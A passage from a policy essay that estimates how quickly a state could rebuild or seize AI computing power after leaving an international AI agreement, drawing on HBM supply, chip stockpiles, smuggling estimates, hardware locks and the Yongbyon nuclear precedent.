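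One could reply that a state in a hurry would do without HBM, as Huawei already does with the 950PR. That chip went into mass production in early 2026, probably with memory similar to the low-power kind in phones, and it accounts for half the chips in Epoch AI's estimate. It has the same processor die as the 950DT and can do the same amount of arithmetic, but it moves only 1.6 terabytes of data a second between processor and memory, compared with 4 for the 950DT.

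How much this matters depends on the work. A language model first processes the user's whole prompt at once, a stage called prefill, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte the chip reads from memory. It then writes its answer piece by piece, and for each piece the chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers that define the model, again. If the weights take up 100 gigabytes, the chip can read them 40 times a second at 4 terabytes a second, but only 16 times at 1.6. The 950PR would therefore lose little speed in prefill but up to 60 per cent in writing. Huawei designed it for prefill and is saving its scarce HBM for the 950DT.

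Patel and colleagues dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models because of how companies now train them with reinforcement learning and because the models must serve many users. Reinforcement learning does require the model to write a lot of text, since training works by scoring many attempts. But "unsuitable" seems too strong for a state that has no better option. It could use more chips, accept slower training, or have the few chips with HBM do the writing. Epoch AI suggests that American AI companies may already be using an Nvidia workstation card for prefill. That card has no HBM, and its memory bandwidth is 1.6 terabytes a second, the same as the 950PR's.

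Simpler packaging would reduce performance more. A state without enough interposers could put the memory on the circuit board next to the processor, as graphics card makers do, and package each die separately instead of joining two. Each chip would then do half as much work, and data that used to cross a few millimetres of silicon would travel over the slower network between chips. Nvidia's B300, which uses HBM and advanced packaging, moves 8 terabytes a second, five times as much as the workstation card.

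Huawei could make about 500,000 H100e a year from domestic memory by producing both the 950PR and chips that use Chinese HBM, compared with 120,000 from the HBM chips alone. The shortage would therefore reduce the quality of China's computing power more than the quantity. H100e does not reflect this loss, because it measures arithmetic but not memory. It can also overstate a chip's performance in other ways. The 910C counts as about 0.8 H100e, but according to McGuire, DeepSeek's researchers found that it performed about 60 per cent as well as an H100.

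Chips like the 950PR would also make inspection harder, because they lack the large HBM capacity that Scher and colleagues expected inspectors to look for.

### Somewhere to put the chips

Very large data centres take longer to build than Colossus did. At the sites covered by Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the time from the start of construction to a gigawatt of total power ranges from 1 year, the plan for xAI's Colossus 2, to 3.6 years. These figures rely partly on the companies' own projections.

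Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the site's first land clearing to 28 February 2025. By 19 October, the site had 239 megawatts of power for its computers and the equivalent of 278,000 H100s. Power for the computers reached 490 megawatts by April 2026 and 946 by mid-June. Total power is usually about 1.3 times the power for the computers, so the site passed a gigawatt in total between 13 and 15 and a half months after work began.

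A state leaving an agreement may not need a site that big for its first chips. All the Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 would have less computing power than Colossus 2 had by June, although they would probably use more electricity for the same work. Those with Chinese HBM would have only a little more computing power than the 100,000 H100s that Colossus opened with.

Existing buildings save time. The first Colossus went into an abandoned Electrolux factory, and xAI doubled its size in another 92 days, according to R&D World. Power is usually harder to find than floor space. In West London, where data centres had taken up much of the grid's spare capacity, some housing developers learned from 2022 onwards that they might wait until 2037 for a connection (Marciniak, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*). A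 factory that already has a large connection avoids that wait. OpenAI's planned data centre in Lordstown, Ohio, will probably use a substation that serves a Foxconn plant there, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. For Colossus 2, xAI put gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner.

A data centre that already runs AI chips is the easiest to reuse. Its operator could install new chips within weeks, but would have to remove old ones unless the site had spare power and cooling. An ordinary data centre also has a grid connection, but AI servers draw so much power that it could hold only a few without new cooling. For a finished but empty building, Epoch AI assumes it takes 150 days from the completion of the roof to the start of operation to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network.

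Finke recommends that states give four months' notice before they leave an AI agreement, based on the fastest build time for a data center. He has in mind a rival outside the agreement that already has its chips and is just starting to build. A member that had to make its chips first would wait longer for the chips than for the data center. The wafers take three to four and a half months, including the first masks, and packaging takes about two more. If construction starts on the same day as the masks, a data center like Colossus is ready before the first chips arrive. Assembling and installing the servers would then add only a few weeks.

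### Compared with the steps after bomb material

The former US officials estimate that a state with enough bomb material still needs about a year to build the weapon. A state with good processor wafers and enough HBM needs about 8 weeks for packaging and perhaps another 5 or 6 to build servers and install them in a hall that is ready. That is a little over three months, so the remaining steps probably take less time for chips than for bombs.

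Engineers can also design the bomb, test the explosives and build the missile while the centrifuges are still producing the material. But they can't shape the core until they have the metal, just as a chip packager can't start without dies.

The chip route is slower because a state needs many chips before they are useful for frontier AI, whereas a single bomb is already a weapon. Frontier AI takes at least thousands of chips, and the largest projects use far more. China's HBM would support about 120,000 H100e a year, or 10,000 a month, so filling a cluster equal to the first Colossus would take ten months. If the state also used chips like the 950PR, it would take about two and a half months. These times start when the first chips are finished and assume a steady supply of everything else. An HBM shortage would matter a great deal for the first hundred thousand chips, but hardly at all for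 the first few thousand if some production was already under way.

### What a state could prepare while it complied

A state could legally do much of the work on data centres before it left the agreement. Large halls, substations, cooling plant and gas turbines all have ordinary uses, and an empty hall contains no AI chips for inspectors to count. Other governments would probably see the hall, since Epoch AI estimates the capacity of data centres from satellite images of their cooling equipment, but seeing it would not prove a breach. The state could also develop its server designs and software, ideally on whatever AI chips the agreement let it keep.

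Ordinary memory is just as easy to justify. CXMT makes large volumes of it for phones and computers, and could presumably continue under most agreements. A chip like the 950PR could then combine a processor from a production line that used to make phone chips with memory from a phone supplier. One reason to take these weaker chips seriously is that this route to AI chips would leave a state with the least to rebuild after it withdrew.

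Advanced packaging has fewer civilian uses, although they are growing. In 2026, Huawei is introducing phone processors made of two stacked layers, and the Chinese company YMTC already bonds wafers together to make flash memory. Both processes differ from mounting HBM on an interposer, but they would keep engineers working and some of the right machines running.

Nearly all HBM goes into AI chips. If an agreement banned new AI chips, the HBM lines would lose their customers and would have to close or go back to making ordinary memory. Phone makers' orders would keep a logic fab busy but wouldn't help the HBM lines. An HBM line would then be much more like Yongbyon's frozen reactor than like a running fab, and its operators might need another two quarters to get stable yields again. Under a quota the lines would keep running, but the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would also have inspectors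 monitor HBM production, so it would be hard to set any HBM aside for later.

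## Whether chips have an equivalent of the sealed stockpile

North Korea may have separated a bomb's worth of plutonium within three months of ending the freeze, instead of well over a year, because the plutonium was already in the fuel rods in the pond. A fab has no comparable stockpile. If a state leaving an AI agreement has to start with blank wafers, the North Korean precedent understates how long chip breakout would take.

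But this argument covers only the fab. The state may also have finished AI chips in its data centres, processor dies and memory in storage, and unfinished wafers on the production line.

### Chips already in data centres

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives each party 120 days to move every cluster above 16 H100e into declared facilities. Each party must then send the inspectorate an updated register of its chips at least every 90 days. Large data centres can stay where they are, and private owners keep their chips. A government that withdrew would therefore have a complete list of the AI clusters on its territory, all with power, cooling and trained staff.

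A stock of chips already in racks would be more useful than North Korea's stock of spent fuel rods, because the chips are finished products. The staff at Yongbyon still had to dissolve the rods and separate the plutonium. A store of plutonium metal would be a closer nuclear equivalent.

How soon the state could train a large model on these chips depends on how the inspectors had restricted them. With the methods of 2025, training a model needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished one. The draft lets inspectors limit those connections, so that a data centre can serve users but can't train. To train, the state would have to replace the cables and switches. This would probably take weeks rather than months, going by how quickly xAI got Colossus running. Where inspectors can't verify how the owner uses the chips, the draft requires the owner to switch them off and lets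 inspectors check that they stay off. A data centre shut down this way would be much like the sealed pond, except that its owner could turn the power back on.

The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about two years to reach that limit. On the same assumptions, the 100,000 H100s that Colossus opened with would take less than three hours. Two other proposals set the limit a thousand times higher, at 10^27 operations, according to *How to Catch a GPU*. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would reach it in about four months, and a million H100s would reach it in about twelve days if they worked together equally well.

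Scher and colleagues recognise that leaving the chips in place may make breakout time too short. They argue that strong verification and the political will to enforce the agreement should be enough. But inspectors can only report that a state has taken over its data centres. Other governments would still have to stop that state, and they might have only weeks to do so.

### How many chips there are, and who knows where

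About 20.2 million frontier AI chips exist worldwide, according to *How to Catch a GPU*, which draws on Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them, or 78 per cent, to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Researchers could probably trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

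Finding the building that houses a chip is harder than finding the company that owns it. Epoch AI had identified the facilities for only 15 per cent of the chips, although it looked only for large sites and used public sources. Satellite images can reveal most data centres of 10,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) or more by showing their cooling equipment, unless the owner hides that equipment. A smaller group of 100 H100e fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

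The forecasters at the AI Futures Project assume that governments would do much better. Their scenario, *AI 2040*, describes a deal between the United States and China, which they present as a recommendation, not a prediction. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by a writer who wrote parts of the scenario, gives their estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. In one branch, a covert project has about 500,000 H100e, compared with about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029.

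These figures are assumptions in a scenario, and they aren't shares of the same total. Half a million is 0.25 per cent of 200 million, while 1.5 per cent would be 3 million. Astral Codex Ten applies the 98.5 per cent to all existing chips in one passage and to China's chips in another, which may explain part of the difference.

Smuggling shows how many chips can go missing. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's. Public allegations account for nearly 300,000 H100e, and about nine-tenths of that comes from two cases, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other involving the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. To estimate a total from the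 allegations, Epoch AI guessed that between 10 and 80 per cent of smuggling comes to light. It then combined the result with a separate estimate based on the number of sellers in China and how much each one sold.

These chips reached China despite American export controls, but selling them there is legal. The Chinese government could presumably find most of them if it wanted to declare them under an agreement. If it kept some back, it would already have those chips when it withdrew from the agreement.

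Even so, the hidden chips would be a small part of what a departing state could use. If inspectors had located 98.5 per cent of its chips, the state would have about 65 times as many in declared buildings as in hidden ones. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculated that a covert project with the hidden chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That is reassuring about a state that cheats while it stays in the agreement, but the calculation doesn't cover one that leaves openly and takes over the declared chips. The same post calls the collapse of the deal the biggest risk of moving too slowly.

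Putting chips in fewer, larger sites would help a government take them over from private companies, but it would also make the sites easier for other governments to watch and, if necessary, disable. Scher and colleagues give easier monitoring and disabling as one reason to consolidate chips. A country leaving the agreement could try to scatter its chips first, but the draft requires 14 days' notice before any chips move, and scattered chips are much less useful for training.

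### Dies and memory in storage

Huawei has used a store of parts much as North Korea used its old fuel rods. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies made by TSMC, in violation of American export controls. It used them to keep making AI chips in 2024 and 2025 while SMIC struggled to start production.

China also stockpiled HBM. Patel and colleagues count 13 million foreign stacks, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them directly. It shipped 7 million of those between 2 December 2024, when the United States announced new controls, and 31 December, when full compliance became mandatory.

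In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the foreign memory to run out by the end of that year and the TSMC dies by about June 2026. The memory may have lasted longer, since Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output includes 430,000 chips that use foreign memory China had acquired earlier. The 653,000 910Cs that Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to produce in 2025 would have needed only about 5.2 million memory stacks, although Huawei's older 910B used some as well. The reserves therefore seem to have supported large-scale production for one to two years.

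A state with both dies and HBM in storage would only need to package them and build the servers, so its first chips could be running in a little over three months. North Korea may have needed slightly less time to get a significant quantity of plutonium from its stored fuel. Without a reserve, the state would wait more than six months for new HBM before it could start packaging.

Inspectors might overlook such a reserve. The draft treaty monitors the production of logic dies and HBM, but its register covers clusters of AI chips. HBM stacks a state bought before the agreement would not be in the register, and it is unclear whether unpackaged dies would be. A stack is only about a centimetre across, so an ordinary warehouse could hold a very large number.

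Old AI chips are another source of memory. Patel and colleagues report that two companies, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, supplied China with nonworking chips that had HBM attached. The draft would close this route, at least on paper, by counting a broken chip as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction and by banning the salvage of parts without permission.

Samsung's rush of shipments also shows a danger of a long notice period. The draft requires a state to announce its withdrawal twelve months ahead. If suppliers kept delivering during that year, the state could stock up on whatever it expected to lose. To prevent this, the other parties would have to stop deliveries on the day of the announcement, and inspectors would have to keep counting memory until the withdrawal took effect.

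### Wafers still on the line

If the fab was making phone processors, its unfinished wafers are useless for AI. If it was making AI chips under a quota, the unfinished wafers are a kind of stockpile, whose size can be roughly estimated with Little's law.

Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, with at most 20,000 of them for Ascend chips. If SMIC started 20,000 Ascend wafers a month and each spent 80 to 128 days in the fab, 53,000 to 84,000 would be in production at any time. Epoch AI's assumptions imply a low yield for Huawei's newer processors, about 25 working chips per wafer. At that yield, the wafers in production could supply the dies for 1.3 to 2.1 million chips.

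China could not make that many chips, because it would run out of HBM first. But memory makers have unfinished wafers too. Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT will make 2 million HBM stacks in 2026. At that rate, the company would always have at least a million in production, because each takes more than six months to make. Those stacks would be enough for about 125,000 910Cs and would come out over the following six months if the line kept running. A treaty quota could easily make the number smaller.

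### How the stocks age

Plutonium-239, the main explosive isotope, has a half-life of about 24,000 years. The rods that North Korea unloaded in 1994 still held nearly all of their plutonium-239 in 2003. The amount needed for a bomb does not change either, so a sealed stockpile is about as useful to a government after twenty years as it was at the start.

Chips typically fail after a few years of use, and they lose relative value as newer, faster chips appear. If the world had 200 million H100e by 2029, as the AI Futures Project's scenario assumes, all of today's AI chips would make up only about a tenth of the total. A state that seized a five-year-old cluster might then be far behind its rivals.

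An agreement would slow obsolescence. The draft treaty restricts research on better AI chips and allows a cap on production, so there would be fewer new chips to make old ones outdated. If owners replaced worn-out chips, which the cap would allow, the installed stock would stay roughly the same size while the agreement lasted.

Better training methods can also make an old chip more useful. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen threefold each year. If that continued for eight years, as long as the freeze at Yongbyon, a stock of chips could do work that would have taken more than 6,000 times as many chips at the start. The draft also restricts research on training methods, so the real gain would be smaller, but the stock would still become more dangerous over time, unlike a stock of plutonium.

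### Keeping the stock from a state that leaves

The draft treaty requires a state to give up its chips before it withdraws. During the twelve months' notice, the state must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI. It must either put its chip clusters and chipmaking equipment under the control of the treaty's Executive Council or make them permanently inoperable. Scher and colleagues say they found little precedent for such a demanding clause. A state that ignored it would risk what the draft calls Protective Actions, which range from sabotage to military strikes.

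North Korea's case suggests how this could fail. It gave one day's notice before lifting the freeze, and Scher and colleagues note that the sanctions that followed did not stop its weapons programme. The clause would work on a government that wanted to leave for other reasons and had no plan to build forbidden AI. It would also make an early refusal to cooperate a fairly clear warning, but the state would keep its chips if nobody was willing to act on that warning.

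Hardware locks would work without the cooperation of a withdrawing state. Scher and colleagues describe a licensing scheme in which each new AI chip has a built-in lock and stops working without regular approval from several parties. If a state withdrew, the others would stop approving its chips. The length of a licence would largely determine the state's breakout time with those chips. Three-month licences, for example, could allow up to three months of use. A more drastic version is a pair of killswitches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters.

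The main weakness is that the departing state has the chips, so its engineers can open them, study them and try different attacks for as long as they like. Scher and colleagues think that current chips are probably not secure against a national government, and they use an estimate by Aarne, Fist and Withers that better mechanisms would take two to five years to develop. That estimate assumes that states try to break the locks secretly and face serious consequences if caught. A state that has already left has much less reason to hide its attacks, so the locks would need to be stronger than the estimate assumes.

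Older chips are also a problem. Scher and colleagues are optimistic that owners could retrofit tracked chips with locks within one or two years, but untracked chips would stay unlocked. Governments may also be reluctant to accept the locks. The United States and China would each have to trust the other not to shut off its data centres during an unrelated dispute, and both would worry about a third party learning how to use the killswitch.

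Another option is to put important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy the chips if their owner withdrew from an agreement. Chinese customers already use a similar arrangement for commercial reasons, renting AI chips in foreign data centres, which American rules generally permit. Epoch AI leaves those chips out of its smuggling estimate because they never enter China. If an agreement collapsed, the Chinese government couldn't seize them, and the host countries could cut off access within hours.

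The arrangement would then depend on the host, which might side with the country leaving the treaty, give in to threats, keep the chips for itself or lose track of them. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved that the missing 50,000 or so went to China, but a treaty would need better records. The largest powers may also refuse to put computing they consider vital under another country's control.

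*How to Catch a GPU* treats a complete shutdown as the last resort when monitoring fails, because the operator should be able to cut the power to a whole site from one point. This works well as long as the operator obeys the inspectors, but after a government withdraws from the agreement, the operator answers to that government instead.

### How much the fab would add

If none of these measures worked, a state could have all its installed chips within weeks of leaving, and its fabs would matter only if it needed more chips.

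The fabs would at first add little to the computing power China already has. If the estimated 660,000 H100e of smuggled chips is about a third of China's total, the country had around 2 million H100e at the end of 2025. Without foreign HBM, Huawei could make about 500,000 H100e a year, roughly three-quarters of it in chips that use ordinary memory instead. Matching the existing stock would take four years at that rate, or more than sixteen if Huawei made only the chips with Chinese HBM, about 120,000 H100e a year. If the first new chips took six months to arrive, the fabs would increase China's computing power by only about an eighth in the first year. Both the smuggling estimate and Huawei's output are uncertain, but they would have to be very wrong for a year's production to exceed the existing stock.

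Taiwan would be in nearly the opposite position. It makes most of the world's advanced AI processors and exports most of them, so its own data centres probably hold only a small share of them. If it could still get HBM from South Korea, a few months of production might be worth more than everything it could seize.

Fabs also matter more if a state that leaves the agreement cannot use its installed chips. If locks disabled them, a foreign host kept them, or other governments bombed the data centres, the state would have to make new chips, and it would make them without locks. An agreement that relied on locks would therefore have to guard the fabs at least as carefully as the data centres.

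The agreement's length and its rules on replacements also matter. If it banned new AI chips for ten years, most of the installed ones would wear out, and a state that left the agreement would depend on its fabs and whatever parts it had stored. If it allowed replacements, the state would still have a working stock to seize.

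## The case against using nuclear precedents at all

How quickly a fab could be repurposed, compared with Yongbyon's restart, depends on which chips and parts are already in storage, whether foreign suppliers keep delivering, and how much HBM is available. With so many conditions, a critic could reasonably say that the nuclear cases are no guide at all, and that an estimate based on them might be too high or too low. Several writers reject nuclear comparisons for AI, but they mostly discuss treaties and institutions, so only some of their objections apply to timing.

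### What the critics object to

Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations and Lauren Kahn of CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, argue in the AI Frontiers guest commentary *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) that AI differs from nuclear technology in three ways. One is that AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas nuclear power supplies less than 10 per cent of the world's energy and matters politically mainly because of nuclear weapons.

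Another argument is that AI has no excludable input, one that a few suppliers can withhold and nobody else can get. A bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium. The closest equivalent for AI is computing power, which Horowitz and Kahn consider a poor match. Smugglers have taken Nvidia chips into China despite export controls, Chinese companies may eventually learn to make what TSMC and ASML make, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

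Their last difference is about strategic value. Even an old, crude bomb changes a state's standing as soon as the state has it. AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine, because a state gains more as its systems improve and doesn't acquire the technology at a single moment.

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg object instead that the usual method of arms control can't work for AI. They describe that method as "count-and-cap", meaning that inspectors count the weapons and a treaty limits the number. In their view, states compete in AI through their industrial bases, with computing power, fabs, talent and energy. The same model can also draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign, and an inspector would find no change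 in the inventory. According to a note at the end of the paper, Claude 4.7, an AI model, largely wrote the section containing this argument, and Dodge and Hochberg then edited it.

Dodge and Hochberg disagree with Horowitz and Kahn about whether anyone can control chips. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to deny China chips and chipmaking tools, and they cite estimates that such chokepoints have a half-life of five to ten years. Horowitz and Kahn also call the present concentration temporary, so the disagreement is partly about how long it will last. If a state withdrew in the next few years, suppliers could probably still withhold their products that day, which is what matters for a breakout.

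### Which objections affect timing

Some of these arguments are about whether governments should sign an AI agreement at all. Dodge and Hochberg expect China to cheat, and point to German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of Cold War treaties. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that traditional arms control is ill-suited to artificial general intelligence. Even if these arguments are right, they don't show how quickly a fab could change its product after an agreement failed.

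AI's wide range of uses affects timing only indirectly, since civilian demand makes an agreement more likely to leave advanced fabs running.

According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), a country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium, so either step is a warning, but there is no equally sharp line between civil and military AI. A fab with a quota of AI chips would likewise cross no technical line by exceeding it. But the line was also blurred in Iran, which enriched its own reactor fuel and could exceed the agreed enrichment level in a day with the same machines. The contrast is strongest for countries that import their fuel, which aren't the usual precedents for breakout.

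The count-and-cap objection does affect timing. Even if inspectors know exactly how many AI chips a state has when it leaves a treaty, they can't tell from that count how fast it can make more, which depends on its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), packaging lines, spare parts and electricity. A state with few chips and a strong industry might overtake one with many chips and no fabs. Scher and colleagues partly allow for this by letting their treaty's council also cap yearly production, but a cap on output leaves the machines in place.

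The most important objection is that each additional chip improves a state's position only a little. A breakout time needs an end point, so someone would have to decide how many chips count as having broken out.

### A significant quantity of chips

The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The agency warns against confusing this with a critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. The significant quantity is also partly a convention. An advisory group proposed the figures in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*.

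Still, physics limits how far off the significant-quantity convention can be, because too little plutonium won't explode. If a skilled weapons programme needed only half a significant quantity, Yongbyon's reactor would have made enough in about eight months instead of sixteen. A government could still plan around an error that large.

Chips have no equivalent of critical mass, and the draft treaty's threshold for inspection, 16 H100s, is a compromise between several aims. *Article V Chip Consolidation*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defends the threshold by arguing that training on so few chips is probably low-risk and that very few individuals own more. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) define large-scale computing as the use of thousands of advanced AI chips for several months, but add that a limit of hundreds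 of thousands might be more practical. They avoid tying the definition to today's best chips because consumer hardware may one day provide an industrial amount of computing power.

A chip equivalent of the significant quantity could be the number of H100s needed to reach a given training limit in a month. If 16 H100s need two years to perform 10^24 operations, about 390 could do it in a month, provided they worked together equally well. The European and Californian figures in the table come from a reader's comment on MIRI's LessWrong post about the draft treaty's limits. Models that reach those thresholds fall under extra rules but aren't banned. The last column assumes production of 10,000 H100e a month, roughly what Chinese HBM could support in 2026.

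| Training limit, in operations | Where it comes from | H100s needed to reach it in a month | Time to make them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | The MIRI draft treaty | 390 | About a day |
| 10^25 | The EU's AI Act | 3,900 | 12 days |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53 | 39,000 | 4 months |
| 10^27 | Two other proposals for AI agreements | 390,000 | More than 3 years |

These times start when the first chips are finished, four to six months after the fab orders its masks if HBM is available. For the two lower limits, nearly all the breakout time is spent waiting for the first chips, so it hardly matters which of the two an analyst chooses. For the highest limit, the wait is a small part of the total. The same fab with the same suppliers could have a breakout time of about four months or nearly four years, depending on the limit. The one-month training run is also arbitrary, since a state willing to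 train for a year would need only a twelfth as many chips.

Nobody knows which row of the table is right. MIRI acknowledges this about superintelligence and calls its own limit a gamble that 10^24 operations won't be enough to build one. It chose a low number because of that uncertainty. The right number also falls as training methods improve. Earlier research put the rate at threefold a year, and MIRI thinks it may now be well above that. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) adds that some models gain abilities by doing more computation when people use them, without any new training run. A limit on training would not cover those gains.

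Daley expects governments to settle such numbers politically. In early 1963, Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and Washington asked for seven. Each figure reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept rather than a finding from seismology.

Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence could give AI the all-or-nothing value of a first bomb by giving its creator a lasting advantage, though they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. The concession matters because governments would probably sign something like the MIRI draft only if they feared such an advantage. There might well be a decisive number of chips in that case, but nobody would know what it was. The IAEA's definition suggests how to proceed, since it is based on what inspectors cannot exclude. Applied to AI, that test would favour a low threshold, so the breakout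 time would be close to the time needed for the first few hundred or few thousand chips.

### Rivals' chips

A first bomb is valuable to a state even if its rivals have thousands, but a state that wants to lead in AI needs enough chips to compete with everyone else. A cluster of 100,000 H100e would have added about 5 per cent to China's estimated stock at the end of 2025. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, where the world has 200 million H100e by 2029, the same cluster would be only 0.05 per cent of the total.

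*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models this problem mathematically, with a leader and a follower that have agreed to pause. In the main example, a follower that is six months behind and breaks the agreement at the start catches up in 12 months. If it has as much computing power as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months. In the model, the monitoring needed to deter a breakout is inversely proportional to the catch-up time, so deterring the second follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but they show how much the catch-up time and the monitoring required can change without any change to either side's fabs.

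Other writers on AI agreements also measure a state's progress against that of its rivals. Finke wants a notice period long enough for the signatories to stay ahead of a non-signatory that is adding computing power. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares agreements by how much the first state to defect would improve its chance of winning an AI race. On either test, one country's breakout time means little without an estimate of what the others could do in the same period.

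### Baker's reply, and its limits

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) defends using nuclear experience for a different purpose. He studied how inspectors checked nuclear agreements and asked whether similar methods could work for AI systems trained on thousands of specialised chips. He did most of the work as a contractor with OpenAI's policy research team.

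Baker thinks much of the nuclear experience carries over. Nuclear inspectors already deal with equipment that has both permitted and forbidden uses, with commercial and military secrets, and with governments that have the means to deceive them. States declare their stocks of nuclear material, and they could declare their AI chips in much the same way. Baker concludes that the main obstacles to verifying an AI treaty could become no worse than those that governments overcame in the nuclear case. This would require preparing secure and affordable ways to check what chips are doing, and a limited inspection system that governments could later expand.

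Other parts of the nuclear precedent don't apply to AI. Enriching uranium to weapons grade scatters particles that inspectors can detect from some distance, and Baker knows of no obvious equivalent for AI. Nuclear inspectors have also never had to work out from code or hardware what a computer was being used for. Governments negotiated nuclear inspections after clear demonstrations of what the weapons could do, whereas some of the risks from AI are still speculative.

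Another difference, according to Baker, is that a few companies dominate the supply chain for advanced chips, whereas uranium mines, processing equipment and nuclear facilities are relatively spread out. This is a problem for Horowitz and Kahn, because a small group of suppliers can usually withhold a product more easily than a large one. If uranium is an excludable input, advanced chips should be one too, as long as so few companies can make them. Baker doesn't draw this conclusion, but it follows fairly directly from his comparison. It also strengthens the case that a cut-off would slow a fab more than it slowed Yongbyon.

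His study contains much less about speed, but it shows how unusual the North Korean restart was. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all pursued nuclear weapons by building secret facilities while under IAEA safeguards. Iraq's secret programme used buildings next to its declared sites. Openly restarting a frozen site is a rarer way to break out, and the evidence on its timing comes mainly from North Korea in 2003 and Iran after 2019. Two cases are very little evidence for a general rule, especially since Iran's programme had never fully stopped.

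Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and offers a broader defence of the comparison. She finds that it can be useful even where the technologies differ a lot. Researchers can draw on it for a vocabulary for strategy and for examples of failed policies, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. None of those uses involves predicting how many months something will take. Such predictions depend heavily on how similar the two cases are, because a missing stockpile or a foreign supplier can change the answer by a year. Hatz also notes that arguments from nuclear history have a basic weakness, because that history happened only once and offers no direct counterfactuals.

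### Other yardsticks

If nuclear sites are a poor guide, an analyst could look at factory conversions instead. The best-known ones took place in wartime. In 1942, American carmakers stopped building civilian cars and started making tanks, trucks and aircraft engines. As in a breakout, the government could override ordinary customers and was willing to pay almost any price. But the carmakers had friendly suppliers, and nothing they made needed the precision of a modern chip.

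| Yardstick | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen nuclear sites | A state leaving an inspected agreement, with staff and material in reserve | Foreign service, mass production, and dependence on rivals' stocks |
| Wartime conversion | A running industry under government orders | Hostile suppliers and extreme precision |
| Sanctioned chip companies | The loss of foreign tools and engineers | A complete cut-off by every supplier at once |
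| Fab accidents | The time to restart machines and refill a production line | A change of product, and suppliers who refuse to help |
| Commercial fab conversions | A new product in an existing building | Urgency, secrecy and sanctions |

Each factory precedent has its own bias. Recoveries from fab accidents probably make a restart look too quick, because suppliers were eager to help. The conversion at Lehi was unhurried, so it may make repurposing look too slow. Among sanctioned companies, Fujian Jinhua nearly collapsed while SMIC grew, so their experiences suggest opposite conclusions.

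The safest approach is probably to divide a breakout into steps and take the evidence for each from the closest case. Fab accidents are the best guide to restarting machines, and sanctioned companies are the best guide to losing engineers and parts. But the steps may affect one another. A fab needs its toolmakers most when it is changing its product, so losing them halfway through a conversion could do more damage than either kind of case suggests.

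None of the industrial cases involves a state that broke a security agreement and had to expect retaliation, possibly military. The nuclear cases are still the closest precedent for that. They give some idea of how soon inspectors lose access, whether sanctions change a government's mind, and how long it may pause between steps to bargain.

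## A worked comparison of breakout times

With an estimate for each step of a breakout, an analyst can add up the steps and see which ones matter most. The formulas below are simple ones based on the evidence for each step, and several inputs are guesses, marked as illustrative. The totals are more useful for showing what a breakout time depends on than for predicting one.

### The nuclear sum

For bomb material, the time has two parts:

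breakout time = restart delay + (quantity needed − stock on hand) ÷ production rate

If the stock is at least as large as the quantity needed, the second part is zero.

North Korea's reactor took 7 to 11 weeks to restart and made about 6 kilograms of plutonium a year. Without an existing stock, restarting the reactor and producing a significant quantity of 8 kilograms would have taken about 18 months, plus time for cooling and reprocessing. But the old fuel rods already contained 25 to 30 kilograms, so the only remaining step was reprocessing, at just under three months in all.

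The existing stock of plutonium helps less when the target is larger. Ten significant quantities come to 80 kilograms, and the old rods held only about a third of that. The reactor would have needed eight to nine years to make the rest.

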